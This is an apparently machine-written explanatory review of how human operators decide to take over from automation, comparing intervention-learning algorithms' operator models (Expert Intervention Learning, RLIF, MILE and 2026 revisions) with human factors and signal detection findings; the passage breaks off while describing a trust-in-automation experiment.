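# How People Decide to Take Over from Automation, and Whether Intervention-Learning Algorithms Model It Correctly

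## What is a takeover, and what does it mean to decide one by a value threshold?

A takeover happens when a person supervising a machine, called the operator, replaces the machine's control with their own. For example, a driver brakes while cruise control is holding the speed, a plant operator switches a valve from automatic to manual, or a programmer stops a coding agent and writes the fix by hand. Human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment, has examined the operator's decision for more than forty years. Machine learning researchers took up the subject later, and now train robots and software agents on records of when people took over from them, a practice known as intervention learning. To learn from a takeover, they need an account of why it happened. The usual account, the value-threshold rule, is that people take over when the value of the machine's behaviour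 falls short by more than a set amount. The human factors evidence bears directly on how well this rule describes real operators.

### Supervisory control

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, describes supervisory control as an arrangement in which a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it. The computer runs the process by sensing its state, acting, and sensing the result. The name comes from the supervision of staff, where a manager gives general directives and subordinates work out the details and report back a summary. In the simplest case, an elevator operator sees a passenger about to step in and presses the button that reopens the closing doors.

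The operator's work cycles through five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. Sheridan and Hennessy define intervening broadly, to include both emergency action by hand and interrupting the automatic loop to switch tasks or do maintenance. The scheme has lasted, with changes. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with AI coding agents and had them diagram how they supervised the agents. The resulting framework has seven stages, including waiting, reviewing the agent's work and fixing code by hand.

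Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that monitoring an automatic system is close to impossible. Her starting point was that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they could not think how to automate. These are mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails, and people do both badly for reasons that automation itself creates.

One reason is attention. Laboratory studies of vigilance, beginning with Norman Mackworth's work published in 1950, found that after about half an hour even highly motivated people can no longer effectively monitor a source where very little happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for the drift it causes until the process is beyond control.

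Manual control skill deteriorates without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching may, on taking over, make the process swing around its target as a beginner would. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant is doing, which someone who has to take over suddenly cannot do. Later researchers called this loss of skill and awareness the "out-of-the-loop" problem.

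Bainbridge's most serious irony is that the company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. When a computer weighs more variables than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge relied on earlier studies and industrial cases rather than an experiment of her own, and her claims of impossibility are stronger than the evidence she cites. Still, the difficulty matters for any theory in which people compare the machine's action with a better one, because they must be able to tell the two apart.

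### Who starts a takeover, and why

Some takeovers start with a takeover request, which is a signal from the machine for the operator to take control. The machine gives it when it detects that it has failed or is about to meet conditions it cannot handle. All other takeovers are unprompted, and operators start them for two different reasons. They may think something is going wrong, as when a car drifts toward the edge of its lane. Or they may want control for another reason while the machine is working well, as when a driver switches off the assistance before a planned turn.

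Takeovers for personal reasons are easy to overlook, and they also happen outside driving. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She used the example to show how much people value their skills. Operators who stay in practice know they can cope when they have to, and their status at work also depends on their skill. She does not suggest that the automatic controller was running the plant badly.

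Driving research uses a standard vocabulary for who is responsible for what. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body, has six levels, numbered 0 to 5, of which studies of takeovers mostly need three:

- At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed. Adaptive cruise control, which manages speed, is the familiar example.
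- At Level 2 the system controls both together, but the driver still has to watch the road and supervise.
- At Level 3 the system does all of the driving within set conditions, such as slow stop-and-go traffic on a freeway. The person need not supervise, but has to be ready to respond to a "request to intervene".

At Level 0, the person does all the driving. At Levels 4 and 5, the car can bring itself to a safe stop, so safety no longer depends on anyone taking over.

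Under Levels 1 and 2, drivers intervene "as necessary" and also take over the whole task "whenever required or desired", which includes taking over for a planned turn. At Level 3, people mostly take over in response to a request, but the standard also expects them to react to an evident failure, such as a broken suspension part, which may not trigger any signal. The levels describe roles rather than conduct, so, as SAE International points out, a driver who neglects the road under adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver.

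### Action value and the threshold

The value-threshold rule comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. Its vocabulary is small. The state is the situation at a given moment, and an action is what the agent does in it. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step. The action value, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s and then following some policy from there on:

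Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) gives the example of a household robot moving quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. Would you stop the robot? Would you stop it if the jar were plastic?

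Suppose the robot is carrying a plate to the dishwasher. Delivering the plate gives a reward of 10 and ends the task, and γ is 0.9. The robot can go round the jar, which is safe and takes two steps, or straight past it, which takes one step but has a 20% chance of knocking the jar to the floor and ending the task. Going round is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the jar is glass and breaking it gives a reward of −40, going straight is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0. If the jar is plastic and dropping it gives a reward of −5, going straight is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7.

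The robot heads straight for the jar, and the person watching would have gone round. By the value-threshold rule, the person takes over if their own action beats the robot's by more than a fixed margin:

Q(s, h) > Q(s, m) + δ

where h is the action the operator would take, m is the action of the machine, and δ (delta) is the threshold. With δ = 5 the operator steps in for the glass jar, where the gap is 9, and lets the robot carry on past the plastic one, where the gap is 2. With δ = 1 the same operator would step in both times. The inequality is the one that Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, use to simulate a human supervisor, with some randomness added so that the simulated person does not always obey it.

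The threshold exists because stepping in takes effort, and small shortfalls are not worth it. Korkmaz and Bıyık include this effort explicitly in their version, as a term that makes takeovers rarer the harder they are to perform. The threshold δ sets how bad things have to be before the operator steps in, so it differs from the criterion in signal detection theory, which is how much evidence of a fault an observer requires before responding.

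In this form the rule does not account for takeover requests, and it fits the planned turn only awkwardly. For the rule to be useful in training, Q has to measure how well the machine is doing the task it was set. Q could also include the driver's wish to leave the road, since a car that passes the driver's exit is doing badly from the driver's point of view. But if any motive can count toward Q, every takeover satisfies the rule and it predicts nothing.

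### What a takeover tells the learner

In *Learning from Interventions*, by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, an expert lets a rally car drive itself, takes control when it skids toward the edge of the track, brings it back and then hands control back. The simplest way to use this record is to copy the expert's steering, which teaches the car how to recover from a skid. But the timing of the takeover also shows that the middle of the track is better than the edge.

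Copying alone can even teach the wrong thing. Luo and colleagues imagine a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy trained to imitate that would learn to brake hard at the last moment, but it should learn to avoid such situations.

Korkmaz and Bıyık argue that the long stretches without a takeover are informative too, because if the operator chose not to step in, the robot's actions were good enough. Spencer and colleagues make the same inference, and count the car's behaviour as good enough even where the expert would have driven differently. This inference is attractive because takeovers are rare, so an algorithm that also learns from the stretches between them has far more data.

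Learning from takeovers depends on having the right model of why people take over. If a driver takes over to leave the motorway, an algorithm based on the value-threshold rule will assign a low value to the seconds before, even though the car did nothing wrong. If an operator has stopped paying attention after forty minutes of watching, as Bainbridge would expect, the same algorithm will count the lack of a takeover as approval.

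Researchers also need such a model for a more practical purpose, simulating people. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q-OIL* that most development of these algorithms relies on simulated people because experiments with real people are slow and expensive. The simulation combines a gating function, which gives the probability that the person steps in at each moment, with a policy for what the person does next. If the gating function is wrong, researchers may pick the algorithm that works best with the simulated person rather than with real people.

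### A car closing on a slower one

Driving makes the rule easier to examine because the physics is simple. Suppose a car under driver assistance is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and another car 60 metres ahead in the same lane is travelling at 15 m/s. The closing speed is 10 m/s, so if neither car changes speed, they will collide in 60 / 10 = 6 seconds, which is called the time to collision. Its inverse, closing speed divided by remaining distance, is called looming, and here it is 10 / 60, or 0.167 per second. A driver can see looming more or less directly, because it is the rate at which the image of the car ahead grows relative to the image's current size.

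If the assistance system does nothing, the situation develops as follows. The last column gives the steady braking needed to just avoid contact, calculated as the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap.

| Time elapsed (s) | Gap (m) | Time to collision (s) | Looming (per s) | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 6 | 0.167 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 40 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 20 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
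| 5 | 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Waiting for the first two seconds raises the necessary braking only from 0.83 to 1.25 m/s², and the system may still slow down by itself. Between four and five seconds, the necessary braking doubles. The gap in value between braking now and letting the car continue therefore starts small and widens quickly, and the driver brakes when it passes δ. A driver with a low threshold might brake at 50 metres, and one with a high threshold at 25.

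However, the driver cannot see the machine's next action and has to guess whether the system has detected the slower car and is about to brake. The value on the machine's side of the inequality therefore depends on what the driver expects the car to do. Two drivers with the same δ but different expectations will brake at different distances. A third driver may brake at 60 metres to take the next exit, without considering the system's performance. A log of speed, gap and brake pedal would not show why a driver braked.

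## What do intervention-learning algorithms assume about the person who takes over?

Takeover logs don't record why the operator took over, so designers of learning algorithms assume a reason and express it as a small mathematical model of the operator. Early methods assumed very little about the operator. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) modelled the operator as taking over whenever the state leaves a "permitted set" the operator considers safe, and trained the agent only on what the operator did while in control.

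Methods that also learn from the timing of takeovers need a more exact model of the person, because that model determines how to interpret the period before a takeover. The main examples are Expert Intervention Learning (2020), RLIF (2023), and MILE (2025). Work published in 2026 has revised their assumptions, but RLIF remains a standard comparison for newer methods.

### Expert Intervention Learning

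Spencer and colleagues do not ask their robot to drive as well as possible. Teaching it the best action everywhere would mean consulting the operator about every situation, so they settle for driving that the operator is content to leave alone. Their model of the operator has three rules:

1. The operator regards certain combinations of state and action as good enough. This set is G.
2. While the machine stays in G, the operator does not intervene, even if they would have acted differently.
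3. As soon as the machine leaves G, the operator takes over and brings it back.

The algorithm learns a score for every combination of state and action. Spencer and colleagues write the score as Q, but it is a cost, so a higher number is worse. With B as the threshold, the rules become two conditions:

cost(s, a) ≤ B inside G

cost(s, a) > B outside G

The score is written as Q, but it is not an action value. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) explain in *Expert Intervention Learning*, the journal version of the work, that the problem contains no reward, so the score does not have to add up over time as future rewards do. It only has to separate good behaviour from bad, so B can be any number, and they used 0.

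While the operator is in control, their action must also have a lower cost than every other action available in that state. This part of the training is ordinary imitation.

The log records when the operator took over, but not when the machine left G. The algorithm therefore marks a window of steps just before each takeover as bad, and everything earlier as good enough. It can also mark the start of the operator's recovery as bad, since the machine may still be in trouble. In experiments with a one-tenth-scale car, Spencer and colleagues set the window before the takeover to 15 steps, or about 3 metres of driving, and left the recovery unmarked because their operator was skilled. They chose 15 because the car's controller plans 15 steps ahead, so a bad position usually results from a plan it chose about that long before, and because they considered the operator's reaction time much shorter.

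Training then uses a penalty to adjust the costs. Suppose the threshold B is 1 and a step has a cost of 0.5. If the step lies inside the window, the penalty is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and training raises the cost towards the threshold. The algorithm doesn't change the cost of a step outside the window.

Spencer and colleagues call this a "coarse model of human intervention". The coarseness allows a mathematical guarantee that, over enough rounds of training, at least one of the learned policies does nearly as well on the labels as the best single policy chosen in hindsight. The guarantee does not cover whether the labels match what the operator meant. Spencer and colleagues leave trust, the operator's internal state and differences between operators to future work, and they acknowledge that a human has no precise internal cost function or threshold. In the test with a human operator, they asked the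 person to intervene as consistently as possible, based on collisions and jerky steering, so the instructions helped produce the steady threshold that the model needs.

### RLIF

RLIF, by Luo and colleagues, assumes that detecting a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. A person may see that a robot arm is about to miss the hole without being able to insert the peg themselves. RLIF therefore gives a reward of −1 to the step immediately before a takeover and 0 to every other step. It then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that collects as few penalties as possible, rather than treating the operator's actions as an example to copy.

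Luo and colleagues' real robot received ten commands a second, and an operator took control by touching a 3D mouse, so the −1 penalty applied to only a tenth of a second of behaviour. Value learning then carries the penalty back to earlier actions. With their discount factor of 0.99, an action ten steps before the penalised one has a value of −0.99¹⁰, or about −0.90, if a takeover is certain to follow. Expert Intervention Learning fixes the length of the bad stretch in advance, whereas RLIF leaves the learning algorithm to work out how far back the trouble began.

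Luo and colleagues' simulated operator obeys the value-threshold rule only with probability β:

probability of takeover = β if Q_ref(s, h) > Q_ref(s, m) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

The symbols h, m and δ are as before, and the suggested β is close to 1, such as 0.95. Q_ref is a reference value function that the simulated operator uses to judge both actions. It can be much better than the operator's own policy, as with a person who recognises a bad insertion but cannot do a good one.

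RLIF itself makes a weaker assumption about the operator, that takeovers correlate with poor behaviour, and this can be enough. With β at 0.95, a step that falls short by more than δ has an expected reward of −0.95, and any other step has −0.05, so an agent that maximises reward will avoid the first kind. The same would be true at β = 0.6, where the expected rewards are −0.6 and −0.4, but the signal would be weaker and the agent would need more data.

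Their theorem is more demanding, because it assumes the noisy rule itself, with β above 0.5. Under that assumption, the amount by which the learned policy falls short of the best possible one is at most

the shortfall of the operator's policy or of the reference policy, whichever is smaller, + δε / (1 − γ)

where ε measures how often the learned policy chooses differently from those policies. If γ is 0.99, δ is 0.3 and ε is 0.1, the last term is 3, on a scale where a perfect policy could earn up to 100. A more tolerant operator, with a larger δ, gives a weaker guarantee.

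The noise in the rule is also a rather odd model of human error. It gives a 5% chance of a takeover at every step, even when the machine is faultless. In a 50-step episode, the maximum length on Luo and colleagues' real robot, a simulated operator who drew a new random number at each step would have a 92% chance of taking over from a perfect robot at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A person who misjudges a situation is more likely to keep misjudging it than to make independent errors ten times a second. Luo and colleagues say that their model may not fully represent real human behaviour, so they also ran the method with a person supervising the robot.

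### MILE

Korkmaz and Bıyık add two things to the operator: the effort of stepping in, and a belief about what the robot is going to do. Robots do not normally announce each action and wait for approval, so the operator, like the driver closing on a slower car, has to decide before seeing it. In MILE the probability of a takeover is

Φ( Q(s, h) − E[Q(s, m̂)] − c )

where m̂ is the action the operator expects from the robot, E is the average over all the actions they think it might take, and c is the cost of the effort. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at zero, about 0.84 at 1 and about 0.16 at −1. Statisticians call this a probit model.

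MILE also assumes an imperfect operator, who chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to its value, so better actions are more likely but not certain. If the only two actions are worth 10 and 9.5, the operator chooses the better one 62% of the time and the other 38% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.62/0.38 is about 0.5, the difference between the two values. This relationship holds for any two actions under that formula, so Korkmaz and Bıyık can replace differences in value with differences in the logarithm of the operator's choice probabilities, and the algorithm works without the reward.

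MILE trains two neural networks, one for the robot's policy and one for the operator's mental model of the robot. Training adjusts both until the formula gives high takeover probabilities where the operator took over and low ones where they did not. The policy network also takes the place of the operator's own policy in the formula, so training moves the robot's policy towards the behaviour that best explains the operator's decisions. MILE uses the periods without a takeover in the same calculation and does not need a window of bad steps.

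Korkmaz and Bıyık set the effort cost, c, by hand rather than measuring it. In simulation, they adjusted c to keep takeovers below 30% of the time. Its values range from 3 for a lunar-landing game to 150 for a button-pressing task, and the spread of the normal distribution, σ, ranges from 1 to 200. For the real robot they used c = 70 and σ = 100. With these values, an operator who expects to do exactly as well as the robot still takes over with probability Φ(−70/100), or 0.24, at each step. Because c has to vary this much between tasks, it reflects the scale of each task's numbers at least as much as an operator's reluctance to take over.

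The simulated people in MILE's experiments took over according to MILE's own formula, so the experiments show that the algorithm can learn from operators who fit its assumptions, but not whether real operators do. Korkmaz and Bıyık themselves give two reasons to doubt that they do. Their model considers only the current state, while a person may, for example, wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way before taking control. It also assumes that the operator's mental model of the robot is accurate.

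### One case in three models

Suppose the best action in some state is worth 10, and the agent is about to take one worth 9.5. The models can differ widely on whether that gap is large enough for the operator to take over.

In Expert Intervention Learning, the natural cost of an action is how far it falls short of the best one. Here that shortfall is 0.5, so if the threshold B is 1, the action is good enough and the operator does nothing.

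Luo and colleagues found that a relative threshold worked well in practice for RLIF. They multiply the value of the operator's action by 0.97, and if the result is more than the value of the agent's action, the operator takes over with probability 0.95. For example, if the operator's action has a value of 10 and the agent's has a value of 9.5, the operator takes over with that probability, because 10 × 0.97 = 9.7 is more than 9.5.

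MILE with c = 1 and σ = 1 gives an intervention probability of Φ(10 − 9.5 − 1) = Φ(−0.5), or 0.31, if the operator would take the best action and correctly predicts the agent's next action. The next table repeats the calculation with the same settings for better and worse actions.

| Value of the agent's action (best = 10) | Expert Intervention Learning, B = 1 | RLIF, relative rule at 0.97 | MILE, c = 1 |
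|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 9.8 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 9.5 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.95 | more than 0.99 |

All three models predict more takeovers as the agent gets worse, and their predictions differ most for small mistakes. Much of the difference comes from the settings. With B at 0.3, Expert Intervention Learning would predict a takeover with certainty at 9.5. With an absolute threshold of δ = 1, RLIF would predict one with probability 0.05. The models assume that a threshold exists, but an operator's actual threshold has to be determined by other means.

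The relative rule sets the threshold at 3% of the value of the operator's action, so the shortfall required for the same operator to take over is 0.3 when that action is worth 10, and 3 when it is worth 100. The rule also works only where values are positive. If the operator and the agent would both choose the same action, worth −10, the rule compares the agent's −10 with 0.97 × −10 = −9.7. Because −10 is lower, it predicts a takeover with probability 0.95, although the operator has no reason to intervene.

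Only MILE lets the operator's expectations change the predicted probability of a takeover. If the operator wrongly expects an action worth 6, the probability rises from 0.31 to more than 0.99, even though the agent was about to take an action nearly as good as the best one. If they expect a perfect action, the probability falls to 0.16. The operator's own uncertainty also affects the prediction. With only the two actions to choose from, the operator would sometimes prefer the agent's, so the overall probability falls from 0.31 to 0.25.

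These probabilities are for a single step, so their effect over time depends on how often the model lets the operator decide. At ten steps a second, if the situation stays the same, a probability of 0.31 per step adds up to 0.84 within half a second. A mild shortfall that the operator would usually tolerate at any one step would therefore probably lead to a takeover almost at once if it lasted. A value of c that suits one control rate may not suit another.

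### Five assumptions

The three models use different formulas but make the same assumptions about people. The *value assumption* is that people decide whether to take over based on how bad the agent's behaviour is for the task. The formulas imply this because each contains a cost or a difference in value. MILE adds effort, but none of the formulas covers takeovers for personal reasons. RLIF relies on this assumption the least, since it can tolerate takeovers for other reasons as long as takeovers remain more likely when the agent does badly.

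The formulas also make the *momentary assumption* that the operator's response depends only on the present state and action. In these formulas, an operator who has just watched the robot fail three times responds to the fourth attempt exactly as they would have responded to the first. MILE comes close to an exception in some simulations, where the robot's observations include the previous three time steps, but the operator's judgement still depends on a single short snapshot.

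B, δ and c are constants. Under the *fixed-threshold assumption*, the threshold is the same for everyone and does not change with time, workload or experience. Korkmaz and Bıyık choose a new c for each task, but they use it for the whole task and for everyone who supervises it. In the journal version, Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that they hard-coded the operator's parameters, and they plan to allow for variation between operators. They also found that learning is worse when the operator is inconsistent.

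The *silence assumption* is that the agent's behaviour was good enough wherever nobody intervened. Expert Intervention Learning states this in its second rule and labels those steps as good enough. RLIF makes the assumption less visibly, by giving steps without an intervention a reward of 0, which is the highest possible because the only other reward is −1. MILE draws a weaker conclusion, since an operator who doesn't intervene may have seen a flaw that was not worth the effort of correcting, or may have expected the robot to do better than it did.

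Finally, the *promptness assumption* is that the operator takes over as soon as the threshold is crossed, so the steps just before a takeover are the bad ones. Suppose a car drives for 60 steps and the operator then grabs the wheel. Expert Intervention Learning with a 15-step window labels steps 1 to 45 as good enough and 46 to 60 as bad. RLIF penalises step 60 alone. MILE ties the takeover to the state in which it happened and treats any delay as chance, because its formula does not include a reaction time. If the real mistake came at step 30 and the operator was slow to notice it, all three would attribute the takeover to the wrong steps, though RLIF could still pass some of the penalty back to step 30 through value learning. Kelly and colleagues warned in a 2018 footnote that HG-DAgger does not suit settings where the operator cannot quickly identify and react to danger.

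| Assumption | Expert Intervention Learning (2020) | RLIF (2023) | MILE (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Makes it | Softens it: takeovers need only correlate with poor behaviour | Softens it: adds effort, and judges the action the operator expects |
| Momentary | Makes it | Makes it | Makes it, and names it as a limitation |
| Fixed-threshold | Makes it: one B | Makes it: fixed δ and β (the relative rule scales with value) | Makes it within a task: c and σ change only between tasks |
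| Silence | Makes it: every step before the window is good enough | Makes it in training: no takeover earns the highest reward | Softens it: a flaw may not be worth the effort |
| Promptness | Softens it: a 15-step window | Makes it: only the last step gets the penalty | Softens it: a takeover can come late, but only by chance |

All three keep every assumption at least in part. The algorithms can still be useful, because a learner can do well with a rough model if the errors are small or cancel out. But the models share most of their weak points, so agreement between them is poor evidence that they describe people correctly.

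### Revisions in 2026

The newer methods mostly change the assumptions that a takeover depends only on the current moment and comes promptly. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that operators who watched the same video of a failing robot several times often marked different moments for stepping in. They therefore treat the takeover signal as random and let it depend on the history of the interaction as well as on the current observation. If takeovers vary like this, the same action in the same state can lead to quite different rewards depending on when the operator reacts, and a single average value hides that variation.

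GAINS therefore learns the distribution of possible outcomes for each action. When the robot has to act, it samples several candidate actions and picks the one whose worst outcomes are least bad, which steers it away from actions that might provoke a takeover. The labels have changed much less than the model of the operator. Zhang and colleagues still give −1 to the step immediately before a takeover, as RLIF does, and do not estimate how late the operator was. They also give +10 for completing the task. In effect, they accept that the penalty often falls on the wrong step and make the learner more cautious about it. Teegavarapu and colleagues go further on memory, replacing the gap between two actions with a test of whether the robot has made progress recently.

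Other work avoids having to model a human supervisor by using a program instead, which can be designed to follow the value-threshold rule. In *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023), a teacher program takes control from a student agent when it estimates that the student's action is worth less than its own by more than a set amount. More recent artificial supervisors also use past information. The one in *UniIntervene* (2026) steps in when the recent trend in estimated values suggests trouble, and leaves the cases it cannot fix to the human operator.

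In *UniIntervene++* (2026), an agent that learns alongside the robot decides when to take over, makes the correction and returns control, while the human serves as a safety backstop. The human then takes over only in situations that the agent missed or could not resolve. A model of the operator fitted to ordinary supervision, where people also correct small, routine mistakes, might not apply to these takeovers.

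## Where should an operator set the criterion for taking over, and where do people set it?

In intervention-learning models, the operator has a number for how good the machine's behaviour is. A real operator first has to judge whether anything is wrong, from evidence such as a flickering gauge or a robot arm that looks slightly off course. Psychologists study this judgement with signal detection theory. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes the monitoring of AI systems in the same terms.

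### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose a plant operator watches a gauge whose readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 when the process is healthy and 2 when a valve has stuck. A healthy process sometimes shows 1.5 and a stuck valve sometimes shows 0.5, so the operator cannot always tell from the gauge whether the valve is stuck.

The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d' (read "d-prime"), which here is 2. The criterion, k, is the reading above which the operator takes over. If the valve has stuck, taking over is a hit and leaving the process alone is a miss. If nothing is wrong, taking over is a false alarm and leaving the process alone is a correct rejection. The two rates that matter are

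hit rate = Φ(d' − k)

false alarm rate = Φ(−k)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution that MILE also uses. With k at 1, halfway between the averages, the operator catches 84% of stuck valves and takes over needlessly on 16% of normal readings. With k at 0, the figures are 98% and 50%. On equal numbers of good and bad readings, the second operator makes fewer correct judgements (74% against 84%), but can tell a stuck valve from a normal process exactly as well. They are only more willing to act.

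In the full theory, the reading is internal to the observer. The observer's eyes, nerves and attention add noise to the gauge's own noise, so d' describes the person and the instrument together.

MILE's formula for a takeover has the same form as the hit rate. With the spread σ set to 1, it is Φ(value gap − c), so the value gap replaces d' and the effort cost c replaces k. When the gap is zero, the formula gives a false alarm rate, Φ(−c).

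### The best place for the criterion

Let p be the probability that the valve has stuck, given the reading. Suppose a miss has a payoff of −50, a false alarm has a payoff of −1, and the two correct outcomes have payoffs of 0. Leaving the process alone then has an expected value of −50p, and taking over has an expected value of −(1 − p). Taking over is better when 50p is more than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 1/51, or about 2%.

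The operator sees a reading, though, and has to work out p from it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a fault are the odds before looking multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reading is with a stuck valve than with a normal process. For the two distributions here, the likelihood ratio at reading x is e raised to the power d'x − d'²/2. It is 1 at a reading of 1 and 7.4 at a reading of 2. It rises with x, so a threshold on p is also a threshold on the reading.

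Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, a review of research on watchkeeping, gives the general formula for the likelihood ratio at which to act:

β = [P(normal) / P(fault)] × [(value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm) / (value of hit + cost of miss)]

The corresponding reading is

k = ln β / d' + d'/2

Psychologists often measure the criterion from the midpoint between the two averages, which removes the d'/2 term from the formula. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* uses this version.

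The best theoretical argument for the value-threshold rule is that it can be derived from the operator's goal instead of assumed. An operator who wants the best average result should take over when the expected value of doing so is higher than that of leaving the machine alone. If the payoffs already include the effort of stepping in, this is the rule Q(s, h) > Q(s, m) + δ with δ = 0.

But the values in this derivation are averages over the operator's beliefs, which depend on how often the machine fails. The following table changes only the fault rate, keeping d' at 2 and a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

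| Fault rate | Best criterion | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Cost per 10,000 readings | Cost of never taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.14 | 97% | 44% | 5,570 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.34 | 75% | 9% | 2,170 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.50 | 31% | 0.6% | 410 | 500 |

A stuck valve produces the same readings in every row, but the chance of a fault that a given reading implies depends on how often faults occur. When faults occur once in 100 readings, a reading of 2 implies a 6.9% chance of a fault, so the operator should take over. When they occur once in 1,000 readings, the same reading implies a 0.7% chance, so the operator should leave the process alone. The threshold on p is 2% in both cases, but the criterion is higher at the lower fault rate, and the best operator there misses 69% of stuck valves.

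An operator who kept the criterion at 1.34 as faults became ten times rarer would lose about 1,025 per 10,000 readings instead of 410, nearly all of it from needless takeovers. Watching the gauge also becomes less worthwhile. At one fault in 1,000, using it as well as possible reduces losses by only 18% compared with ignoring it.

RLIF's simulated operator instead compares the true values of the two actions. For a stuck valve, the gap is 50 no matter how rare stuck valves are, so the operator would take over with probability 0.95 in every row.

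If a poorer gauge cut sensitivity (d') to 1, the best operator would catch 43% of faults at a fault rate of 1 in 100, down from 75%. From a log of takeovers alone, this operator would look more tolerant of faults, but they would only be seeing faults less clearly.

### Sharing the job with an alarm

In many control rooms, an automatic monitor also watches the process and alerts the operator. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) models the monitor and the operator together as noisy channels whose errors partly coincide. Designers usually set the alarm to optimise its own detection and false alarm rates. The paper shows mathematically that this setting is not the best one for the alarm and the operator together.

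A simplified case, in which the alarm's and operator's errors are independent, shows roughly why. Suppose the alarm also has a d' of 2, faults occur once in 100 readings, and the designer has set the alarm's criterion at 1.34, which is best for an alarm working alone. It will sound on nearly 10% of readings, and 12 out of 13 alarms will be false. The chance of a fault is 7.7% after an alarm and 0.28% without one. An operator who also looks at the gauge should therefore use a criterion of 0.28 after an alarm and 1.98 otherwise.

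One person watching one machine needs two criteria, and whether they can apply both depends on how much else they have to do. An operator with other work may check fewer false alarms, and a designer who expects this might make the alarm sound less often. Sorkin and Woods concluded that tuning the alarm to the operator's workload could bring large gains. They analyzed a model, so their result does not show how real operators divide their attention.

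*Human Versus Automation in Responding to Failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes a related calculation, which uses expected value to choose whether a person or automation should respond to failures. It requires the probabilities of a miss and a false alarm for each, the harm or benefit of each outcome, and the prior probability of failure.

For example, the operator with the criterion at 1.34 misses 25% of faults and gives false alarms on 9% of normal readings. Suppose an automatic detector misses 40% and gives false alarms on 2%. At one fault in 100 readings, their costs are almost equal, at about 2,170 per 10,000 readings for the operator and 2,200 for the detector. At one fault in 1,000, the detector's cost is 400 and the operator's is 1,025, but the operator's falls to 410 if they move the criterion to 2.50. The comparison therefore depends on whether people adjust the criterion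 when the fault rate changes.

### Where people put it

People generally move the criterion in the right direction, but not far enough. Psychologists call such a criterion sluggish.

In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested this with 319 people recruited online. Participants saw two squares for 300 milliseconds, one with 100 dots and one with 85, and had to choose the one with more. In some conditions, a cue said that one side was three times as likely to be correct. In others, a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one. An ideal observer would move the criterion equally far in both cases, because β changes by the same factor of three. Participants moved it too little in every condition, and less for rewards than for probabilities.

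The result for rewards is easier to interpret than the result for probabilities, because the cue about probabilities was right on only 66% of trials, whereas odds of three to one imply 75%. Participants received no feedback that would have shown them this. If the difference between the two results carries over to supervision, operators will adjust more to how often a machine fails than to how serious a failure is.

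Feedback and financial penalties may not help much either. As d' approaches zero, ln β / d' grows without limit, so an observer whose evidence is worthless should ignore it and always give the safe answer. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes experiments that put people in nearly this position. Participants had to say whether an item was on a list they had studied, but memory was of little or no use, and one kind of error had serious consequences. They still made that error at least 25% of the time on average, even with feedback after every trial, and a financial penalty produced similar results. Most participants kept relying partly on information they knew was uninformative. A supervisor who behaved like this would give too much weight to how the machine looks at the moment and too little to its record and the cost of a failure.

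In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014) tested whether people respond differently to an automated aid depending on the kind of errors it makes. Sixty students played a simulated mining game. They earned three minerals a second by keeping the mouse on a moving box, and could switch to a hidden window to see whether a cart was ready. They gained 100 minerals for responding to a ready cart and lost 50 for responding to one that was not ready. A tone sounded when the aid classified the cart as ready.

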